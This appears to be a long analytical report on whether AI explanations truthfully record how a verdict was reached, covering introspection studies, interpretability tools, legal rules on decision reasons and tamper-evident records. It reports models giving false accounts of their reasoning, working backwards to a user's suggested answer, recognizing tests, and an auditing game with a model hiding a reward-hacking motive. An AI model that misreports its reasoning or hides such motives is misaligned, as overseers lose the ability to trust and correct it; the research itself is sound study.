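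A model can also describe its choice as arbitrary. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was picking one option only because it had to choose, and that sex should play no part. The gain score can't show whether this is true, because checking it would also take repeated runs.

Models seem to have trouble describing how they combine several relevant facts, whether or not any of those facts is sensitive. Mayne and colleagues checked which changes made an explanation more likely to mislead. For predictions of income, race, sex and age had almost no effect, whereas education and occupation had a clear one. In the dilemmas, the social value of the victims raised the risk by only about 10%. These results don't suggest that misleading explanations mostly hide prejudice. The star question also requires a model to combine several relevant facts.

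### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A model's explanation could help predictors even if the model didn't draw on any knowledge of itself, because another capable model shown the same question and answer might write one just as good. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Models explained | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
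|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Models' own explanations did better than an outside model's in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that isn't available to an outsider who sees only its questions and answers. The difference is real but small. An outside model that knew nothing about how the answer came about still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, which resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves from common knowledge.

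The advantage also doesn't require a model to look back at how it answered. GPT-5.2 may hold the general view that new employees tend to leave, and apply it both when it answers and when it explains. Its explanation would then be a good guide to its opinions without being a report of what happened in that run.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even stronger-looking evidence does not establish introspection, the ability to observe one's own inner states. It sets two conditions. The model must have privileged access to its own states, and it must represent them rather than merely be affected by them. The paper then re-examines experiments that seemed to show introspection.

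In one of these, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences with labels calculated from its own activations, and it learned to label new sentences correctly. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could match the model using only the lists of numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them. The labels largely followed from what the sentences said, so the model could have succeeded by reading the sentences alone. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

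In the other experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic altered Claude models' activations to push them toward a concept, and the models sometimes reported that someone had injected a thought. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open-weight models and added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed able to detect tampering, often reported tampering in these trials too. They also couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when offered both as options, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

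Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments don't establish that models can introspect. The council can also do without their second condition. A smoke alarm isn't aware that it is detecting smoke, but people can rely on it because smoke sets it off and toast mostly doesn't. Similarly, the council needs to know whether the explanation of the verdict would have been different if the verdict's cause had been different.

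### Training models to report on themselves

If models don't explain themselves accurately by default, developers could try to teach them. Li and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and recorded whether its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be. Before training, the model got 9% of these predictions exactly right and hardly ever said that the hint would matter. The trained copy got 83% right. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of similar size, got 58% right when given the same training to predict Qwen's answers. That 25-point gap is a much larger advantage for self-explanation than Mayne and colleagues found.

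Training a model to explain its behavior can also change that behavior, so the model might learn to describe how it behaved before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Introspective Coupling* and found a more encouraging result. One of their tasks used stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A model that flatters its users will judge the same conduct more kindly when it believes the user is the person in the story. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to say whether changing an instruction about who was speaking would change its verdict, using correct answers they had collected before training began.

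By the end of training, some of the model's verdicts had changed. When its old and new behavior called for different explanations, it described the new behavior 82% of the time, although all its training examples described the old. The figure was 79% for multiple-choice hints and 63% for a task about refusing requests. This happened only when the training also discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original behavior. Otherwise, its explanations matched the old behavior better than the new.

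The model might have been relying on patterns in the questions rather than on its own behavior. To check, Guo and colleagues invented nonsense questions for which no model could have a preferred answer, and trained the model to give particular answers without showing it any explanations of them. The model then correctly predicted how its answers to these questions would change without the hint 90.5% of the time. A version that had not been trained on the nonsense questions predicted the first model's behavior only at chance. The ability to explain had evidently carried over to behavior the model learned separately.

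Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report a single number from their own activations, such as how strongly one unit had responded to a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports closely followed the true values on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the value while the model was running, the reports for units in the later layers did not change unless the word came right at the end of the text. The models had learned to guess the number's usual value from the surrounding words. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass, because the report bypasses the state it describes.

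Someone who reports the temperature outside by looking at the calendar has the same problem. They will be roughly right on most days but wrong on an unusually warm day in January, when a report would be most useful. An AI trained to report how much the order of the options influenced it could learn that order usually matters little on policy questions, and say so even when the order decided its verdict.

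Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by overwriting values during training as well, so that guessing from the text no longer worked. But the improvement didn't extend to units or layers left out of the training. A developer would therefore have to train a model on each thing it might need to report, which is hard when nobody knows in advance what will influence a verdict. The paper's main results come from models of one or two billion parameters. Also, explaining a decision may not require reading individual units.

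These findings conflict less than they seem to. Li's and Guo's models had to predict what they would answer without a hint, and a model can probably do this by partly working out the answer again. Tang's models had to report a number they don't normally have to state. The council could use the easier skill. An AI trained this way might correctly say that it would have answered "settle" if the question had listed the options in reverse. But someone would first have to think of asking about the order, because the training questions in both studies named the cue. The training also teaches a model to describe what it would generally do, which may differ from what it did in a particular run, since each run has its own random draws.

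### Putting the AI's explanation to the test

The reply about the risk of disaster is hard to check because "very seriously" fits almost any behavior. The council member could ask something more definite, such as how high the yearly risk of disaster would have to be before people chose to settle now. The AI might answer 1 in 200.

The council's experts can then put the star question to the AI in fresh conversations, 100 times with a stated risk of 1 in 1,000 and 100 times with a stated risk of 1 in 50. If the AI answers "settle" 10 times at the lower risk and 80 times at the higher one, its description of its own behavior was fairly accurate, and the council has learned something about the weights missing from the trace. If it answers "settle" 25 times at each risk level, the size of the risk has little effect on its answers, even if its explanation described the risk as important.

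Like the experts' other reruns, this would show only how the AI tends to answer. To find out what happened in the run that produced the verdict, the experts would need the original text and a way to examine the activations behind it.

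## Reading the model's internal computation

Experts who could read a model's activations might get a record that doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. But activations are unlabeled numbers, so the experts would need a tool to interpret them, and the tool can also be wrong.

### Tracing an answer back through the layers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one token of the answer.

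A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a map of neurons would be unreadable. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the parts of the model that contain the neurons. The substitute has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once, and many respond to one recognizable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final token. They draw these links as a graph, drop the weak ones, and group similar features by hand. The graph also includes whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, marked as unexplained error.

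Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers test it by changing features in the real model and watching the output. For example, Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that Haiku itself used the step through Texas.

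### A sum and a cosine

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two calculations running in parallel. One approximates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

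Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 justifies the answer 95 but is a false record of how Haiku computed it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process that produced the shortcuts it uses.

The other case concerns reasoning written before the answer. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote down 0.8 for the cosine and multiplied by 5 to get 4, which looks like an ordinary derivation. According to the graph, it had got the 0.8 by working backwards:

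suggested answer / next multiplier = 4 / 5 = 0.8

Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku actually computing the square root of 64, and wrong suggestions didn't change its final answer.

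These results are impressive, but Lindsey and colleagues selected them from their successes. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the cosine case, they already had a clear guess what they would find. The graph for that case also doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the suggestion, because the method takes the model's attention to earlier tokens as given. They also warn that finding nothing wrong would be weak evidence that a model is safe, since they could easily have missed the problem.

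A graph also covers only one token, and the researchers needed an hour or two to get the overall picture from each graph. The council's experts would have time to study graphs for the word "wait" and perhaps 20 other tokens, but not for every token in a trace of several thousand words. The graph for "wait" might lead back only to the closing sentence of the trace, and the experts would then have to guess where the decision was made.

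### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a tool whose output takes much less training to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the tool as three copies of the same model. The first, the target, is the unaltered model whose activations the researchers want to understand. They copy its activations from one layer at one token and insert them into the second copy, the verbalizer, in place of a word. The verbalizer then writes a short description of the activations. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to reproduce the original activations.

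Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer. The researchers measure success by

match = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activations)

so 0 means that the description was no help and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which gave a match of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on the match itself raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

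For this to work, a description has to carry information about the activations, but the score doesn't require its sentences to be true. The two copies could even have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The match fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

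In one case, testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model drew more strongly on its own earlier result than on the tool's. This is close to what the council wants, because the descriptions identified a cause that the answer left out, and a second method supported the finding.

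### Unspoken suspicion and a hidden motive

Developers need to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test. The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16% in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In real conversations on Claude's website, the figure was under 1%.

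The researchers got the 26% by taking descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counting the response if any description referred to a test. Under this rule, an independent chance of only about 0.6% per description would be enough to count 26% of responses. Random false alarms can't easily explain the result, because the same rule flagged so few real conversations. The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed the activations toward or away from test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it for comparisons, not as the probability that a model believes it is in a test. Some of the flagged descriptions just named the benchmark, and a model can recognize a benchmark without behaving differently because of it.

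The researchers also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. It had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it identified this motive. Without access to the training data, auditors won only 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, and under 3% without it, even when they had other tools for reading activations. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them, and a real auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

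### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, though the prompt didn't contain them. When the researchers checked descriptions of ordinary texts, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were also more reliable. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the match improved.

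These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text itself, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. The verbalizer is a language model, so it may infer more than the activations contain. Given activations that represent space travel and caution, it might write that the model is worried about irreversible mistakes, because a cautious model might plausibly worry about them. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explained their own behavior in much the same way. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for independent confirmation.

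### Finding causes by editing prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readings help anyone work out why a model did something. Each of the four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools they tested, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

They first needed examples of behavior with known causes, so they built an automated system, CHIVE, to find them. It samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and another AI picks out unexpected behavior. An investigating AI then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses for each edit, and measures how often the behavior still occurs. A separate judge then checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause. Each investigation costs about $2.

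The model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which takes a random whole number from 0 up to max − 1 and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The input names had misled it about what the function did. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 responses, and with "upper" and "lower" it occurred about 57% of the time. Removing the surrounding code made little difference.

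The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Another AI, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools. A natural language autoencoder provided descriptions of activations. An activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations, answered the predictor's questions about a chosen passage. A sparse autoencoder broke activations down into labeled features, similar to those in an attribution graph but without the links between them.

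The table shows how often each predictor ranked a random true claim above a random false one, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

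No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. More tool calls didn't help, nor did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the instructions. The result was the same for a second model and for a model that wrote out its reasoning first.

The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

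### Why a concept can be present without being the cause

The tool outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behavior, but hardly ever connected the two. The descriptions that Opus requested explicitly stated the cause for only three of the 479 true claims (0.6%). Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

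In one failure, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting eliminated the behavior. But xQc is a famous streamer, and descriptions of Gemma's activations were full of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous example. Gemma may well have represented xQc as a famous streamer, but that wasn't why it chose the name.

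A made-up calculation for the star question shows how this can happen. Suppose three concepts are active just before the AI writes its verdict, and each raises or lowers the score for "wait" relative to the score for "settle".

| Concept | Strength | Effect per unit | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | 8 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| "Wait" was mentioned last | 2 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
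| Disaster on Earth | 4 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

The lead is 1, which gives "wait" a probability of about 73%. The order contributes more to this lead than irreversible mistakes do. Without the effect of the order, the lead would be −0.8 and the probability 31%, while without the concept of irreversible mistakes, the lead would still be 0.2 and the probability 55%. A tool that reports which concepts are active would show their strengths, which would make irreversible mistakes look like the main reason. To identify the order's larger contribution, the experts need the effects as well as the strengths, and the effects depend on the model's weights. Real models are more complicated, because concepts change one another's effects from layer to layer.

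Researchers have long had to ask what it proves to find a piece of information in a model's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that early studies found many kinds of information there, and that the question still needs careful thought.

It also helps explain why the tools did better in the auditing game. In that game, training had implanted a strange motive, so the descriptions contained ideas that were not in the prompt, and an auditor could spot them as out of place. In ordinary behavior the cause is usually something in the prompt, which makes it harder to pick out from everything else the model has read.

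Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't test attribution graphs, which estimate effects as well as strengths. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating a list of active concepts as a record, but it doesn't count against the interventions in the Dallas and cosine cases.

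### Training models on the same experiments

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments to train two models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their own behavior. On new investigations, both were about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. The training hadn't covered planted hints, and it carried over to them unevenly. When a user's stated opinion had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B recognized this 82% of the time, with false alarms in 9% of the other cases. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B recognized it only 11% of the time. A different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behavior as well as that model did, so the results showed no sign of the special access to their own workings that Li and colleagues had found in models.

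Training the models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at saying when a hint had mattered rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. An AI trained this way could give the council a more detailed account of its verdict, but one less reliable than the council's own reading of the trace.

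### Detecting unfaithful traces

A less ambitious use of activations is to flag suspicious traces. In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues trained a classifier to do this in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. Their method translates activations into words that the model is inclined to produce later, and tracks how these words change from layer to layer and over the course of a trace. Averaged over five sets of traces, it labeled about 74% or 75% correctly, with faithful and unfaithful traces given equal weight. The best competing methods reached about 65%, and guessing would give 50%.

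At that accuracy, a flag isn't strong evidence that a trace is unfaithful. If 20 of every 100 traces were unfaithful and the method classified 75% of each kind correctly, it would flag 15 unfaithful traces and 20 faithful ones.

The activations also mostly didn't come from the models that wrote the traces. Wang and colleagues fed the finished traces to two small stand-in models and recorded those models' activations. So the classifier may be detecting features of the writing that tend to accompany unfaithful reasoning. That could still be useful for screening, but the council can't use it to find out what happened inside its AI. The researchers describe the classifier's output as diagnostic, not as the true explanation of a model's behavior.

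### Checking the trace behind "wait"

Suppose the experts read descriptions of the AI's activations at 50 tokens of the council's trace, and several mention the chair's preference for waiting, which the trace itself never mentions. The AI had read the minutes, so its activations would probably contain the idea whether or not it affected the verdict. The preference is a possible influence, and the experts can test it by removing the minutes and running the AI again.

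They might have thought of the chair without looking at any activations. Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzling behaviors from the autoencoder study to older Claude models that couldn't have read it, and asked for likely causes. For every behavior, the models named the cause that the tool had revealed among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but it often seems possible to list plausible causes without special tools.

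Researchers can also expose a false trace by editing the prompt, without reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. This is the kind of influence the council worries about, and it occurred on a task with no right answer.

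Activations are most useful for finding causes that nobody can remove by editing the question, such as a habit from training. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with the same hidden motive as the one in the auditing game. When asked for a poem, it tended to follow the poem with a rhyme about having written it. When they suppressed the features for the supposed flaws in scoring systems, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%. The council's experts could similarly look for features that respond to cautious-sounding answers, suppress them, and see whether the AI still prefers "wait". A large change would be evidence of an influence missing from the trace. Finding no change would be weaker evidence against such an influence, because a habit can work through several paths. For example, the habit of recommending chocolate in Lindsey and colleagues' model came mostly from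 paths that didn't involve the features for scoring flaws.

The experts could run this test from partway through the original trace. They would need the same weights and the complete text of that run, including any part of the trace that the product normally discards.

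## What a record of the verdict must contain and when it must be made

The experts can test only what the operator has saved, and nobody can recover a trace the operator has deleted. Someone therefore has to decide what to keep before knowing which questions people will ask. American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because government agencies often think of better reasons for a decision after someone sues them.

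### Reasons given at the time

The main rule, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), is that a court judges an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order. The managers of a utility company had bought its stock while it was reorganizing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, refused to let them profit from the purchase. The Commission said that earlier court decisions required this, but the Supreme Court found that they didn't. The Commission's lawyers also appealed to its experience with reorganizations, which the Court rejected because the Commission hadn't based its order on that experience. The Commission then reconsidered, adopted the argument from experience as its own and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in 1947. The rule had made the Commission take responsibility for the reasons it relied on.

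The Court applied the rule again in *DHS v. Regents* (2020), which concerned a program that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The Department of Homeland Security ended the program in 2017, saying it was unlawful. When a lower court found this explanation too thin, a new secretary wrote a memo with further reasons, and the Supreme Court refused to consider them. An agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add others, partly because its opponents would otherwise have to keep responding to new ones. To rely on new reasons, it has to make a new decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what records of decisions must preserve, draws on both cases.

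An agency can also give a false reason at the time of its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary had added a question about citizenship to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support adding the question. But internal documents, including emails that nobody had written as an explanation, showed that the secretary had wanted the question since soon after taking office and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. A majority of the justices concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back. In the terms used here, the secretary had given a justification in place of a record.

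Courts are nevertheless reluctant to ask officials what they were thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the secretary of agriculture about how he had studied the evidence before setting fees at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court said that he should not have been questioned in this way, just as a judge may not be. Courts still avoid such questioning unless there are strong signs of bad faith.

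The rule about timing also applies to an AI, and if anything it should be stricter. An official who elaborates on a decision may remember making it, but a model can produce a new reason in seconds, and its later explanations are unreliable even when nobody is trying to mislead the council. The operator should therefore elaborate only on what the stored record contains. To offer new reasons, it should run the AI again and issue a new verdict with its own date and record.

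The reluctance in *Morgan* to question officials applies much less well to models. Questioning a model doesn't keep it from other duties or insult a coequal branch of government. Courts also presume that officials act honestly, and officials take oaths and can lose their jobs, whereas a model offers no similar grounds for trust. The concern that officials who expect questioning may deliberate less frankly does partly apply to models. But the experts can read everything the model writes, as long as the developer keeps their reactions out of training.

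### Records that people expect others to read

The committee that sets US interest rates used to tape its meetings so that staff could write the minutes, and most members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts of meetings since the 1970s had survived, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew about the transcripts. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that newer members prepared better and cited more data, but took less part in open back-and-forth. Hansen, McMahon and Prat judged the overall effect to be positive. So the meetings may well have improved while the transcripts became a poorer guide to what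 members privately thought.

People also alter records more directly. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of the 58 who said that record-keeping had changed their organization, 50 thought the change was positive. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. Brandes cites the survey as reporting falsified records, which overstates it a little, since the paper lists falsification as something people might do and doesn't count cases. The mass changes are close enough to falsification to be worrying, though only one anonymous respondent described them.

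This gives the council a reason to base the record on material that nobody writes for readers, such as the AI's settings, the exact text it received, the random numbers that selected each token, and the full transcripts. The operator can add a readable summary, but it shouldn't replace any of these. The council also needs a way to tell whether the file it receives during an audit has changed since the month before.

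### Ten questions for a decision record

According to Brandes, a reader who wasn't present can rely on a record only if it lets them explain the decision, see the limits of what the decision can support, derive it again (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it. What the record says about the decision must also be true. Brandes calls a record that meets all these conditions "sufficient".

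Brandes argues from the four uses that a record should answer ten questions. Brandes includes a question if leaving it unanswered would prevent at least one of the uses. The table lists shortened versions of the questions, with invented answers for the star verdict.

| Question | Answer for the star verdict |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The operator asserts that people would wait after idealized reflection. |
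| Why was the matter unsettled? | Nobody has held the discussion, and the simulated participants disagreed. |
| What material did the decider use? | The briefing, the list of arguments and every transcript. |
| Who or what decided? | The AI ran the simulations, and the operator's review board adopted the result. |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Report "wait" if more than half of the simulated deliberations end that way. |
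| What is the result, and where and how long does it hold? | Advice to this council for two years. |
| What does the result not establish? | That waiting is right, or that any real person has agreed to it. |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Estimates of the risk of disaster on Earth stay roughly the same. |
| Can someone derive it again? | Yes, from the stored model and text, except for the board's choice of participants. |
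| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | A named office, with a list of the grounds it will hear. |

The record should distinguish the AI's output from the board's decision to adopt it. "Most simulations ended in 'wait'" is a computed result. To conclude from it that "people would wait," somebody must decide that the simulations represent people well enough. The record should name whoever made that decision.

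Brandes then separates four properties of a record. Conformance means it has the right form, which software can check. Adequacy means its answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means it truthfully describes the decision, and checking this requires evidence from outside the record. Merits concern whether the decision was right, and a sufficient record can describe a wrong decision.

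A decision record's conformance to a standard format shows very little about whether the record is complete or true. Brandes had earlier written such a format, with software that checks whether a record follows it. The software accepted a record in which all 19 of the fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Brandes added three stricter checks, which look for empty fields, missing details and contradictions such as evidence dated after the decision. He then altered a truthful record of a disputed decision about how to label a product. Human reviewers had split two to one, and an AI system's suggestion had matched the minority's view. Brandes rewrote both dissents as agreement and called the decision unanimous. The false record read well and passed all four checks. Comparing it with the reviewers' own votes, stored on another system, would have revealed the changes.

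In another invented record, a system had applied a rule to a case the rule didn't cover. The record was truthful and complete, so a reader could apply the rule to the listed evidence, get a different result and know where to object.

The ten questions are one person's proposal, and nobody has tested whether readers who get answers to them make better challenges. Brandes tried them on 25 explanations that online platforms had published under EU law after restricting content or accounts. In these explanations, no platform stated whether anyone could derive the decision again or how to challenge it, though the law requires platforms to send information about challenges to the affected user separately. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in a required field for the facts, so requiring an answer clearly doesn't guarantee getting one. A language model graded the explanations and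 Brandes checked the grades, so the exact counts for the more subjective questions are uncertain.

### The choices inside an idealization

The rule and the evidence behind most decisions are fairly easy to state. A verdict about idealized reflection also depends on how someone turned "better informed, clearer and unhurried" into instructions for a computer, and philosophers have shown that those words can be interpreted in many ways.

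David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) asks how an advisor could come to know what many different lives are like. If the advisor samples them one after another, each life affects how the next one feels, so the order matters. Some lives also depend on not knowing about the alternatives, so an advisor who has sampled hundreds of lives can't experience these from the inside. The advisor could forget each life before trying the next, but would then have to recall them all at once to compare them, and it is unclear why a judgment made in that strange condition should be right. Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that what people take from information depends on their character, which the information may change. The fully informed person may therefore have a different outlook from the original person, who can reasonably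 ask why the informed person's wishes should count.

Ordinary information can raise similar problems. Suppose an accurate film of an asteroid impact makes most viewers want to settle other star systems immediately. Viewers might say the film helped them understand the danger, while people who haven't seen it might call it manipulation. Nobody knows whether settling other star systems immediately is right, so that answer can't show which group is correct, and the operator still has to decide whether reflection includes the film.

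A small calculation shows how order alone can reverse a verdict. Take the three arguments from the earlier example, two for waiting with strengths of 6 and 4, and one for settling with a strength of 8. Suppose that simulated participants start to make up their minds early and give each argument half the weight of the one before. If the arguments for waiting come first, the total is

6 + 4/2 − 8/4 = 6

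and the participants choose to wait. In the reverse order it is

−8 + 4/2 + 6/4 = −4.5

and they choose to settle. They have heard the same arguments in both cases.

A record of the verdict should therefore include at least the following choices.

| Choice | How it could change the answer |
|---|---|
| Whose views to simulate | Giving every country equal weight favors the inhabitants of small countries. |
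| What information to provide | Including the asteroid film may produce more votes to settle. |
| Which idealizing changes to make | Making participants calmer may also weaken their fear of extinction. |
| Order of the arguments | An early argument may carry more weight than a late one. |
| Number of runs | A single run may happen to give the less likely answer. |
| Rule of aggregation | A 55% majority decides the question under majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. |
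| Stopping rule | If discussion ends as soon as there is a majority, the minority may never get to make its case. |
| Treatment of dissenting runs | If the runs for settling all give the same reason, leaving them out hides the main objection. |

The record needs to state each choice precisely. "Representative participants" could describe many different samples, whereas a list of the simulated people and the method that produced it would let someone draw the sample again. The record should also give the reasons for each choice. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that people who want to contest an algorithm's decision need to know why its builders made their choices as well as what they chose. They haven't tested this proposal, but it fits the star verdict. The council can hardly object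 to the exclusion of future generations without knowing whether the operator excluded them on principle or because they were difficult to simulate.

With only four options for each of the eight choices, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible procedures. An operator who wanted a particular verdict could probably find a procedure that produced it, so it matters whether the operator made the choices before or after seeing results.

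### Fixing the choices and the results

The operator can commit to a record without publishing it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a secure function nobody can find a second file with the same one. Before the first run, the operator would calculate

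commitment = hash(random number, settings)

and publish the result. The random number stops outsiders from working out the settings by hashing every likely combination. When the operator later reveals both, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the settings haven't changed.

The operator should make a second commitment, covering the transcripts and the result, when it issues the verdict. For a long series of runs, it can use a hash chain, in which each fingerprint also covers the one before:

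fingerprint 2 = hash(fingerprint 1, transcript 2)

If someone edits the first transcript, every later fingerprint changes. But an operator that holds the only copy can edit the transcript and recalculate the whole chain. An outside custodian, such as a court or an auditor, prevents this by keeping a dated copy of the latest fingerprint. The custodian's date is also better evidence than the operator's. One of Brandes's checks flags a record made more than 24 hours after the decision, but he points out that a false date would pass it.

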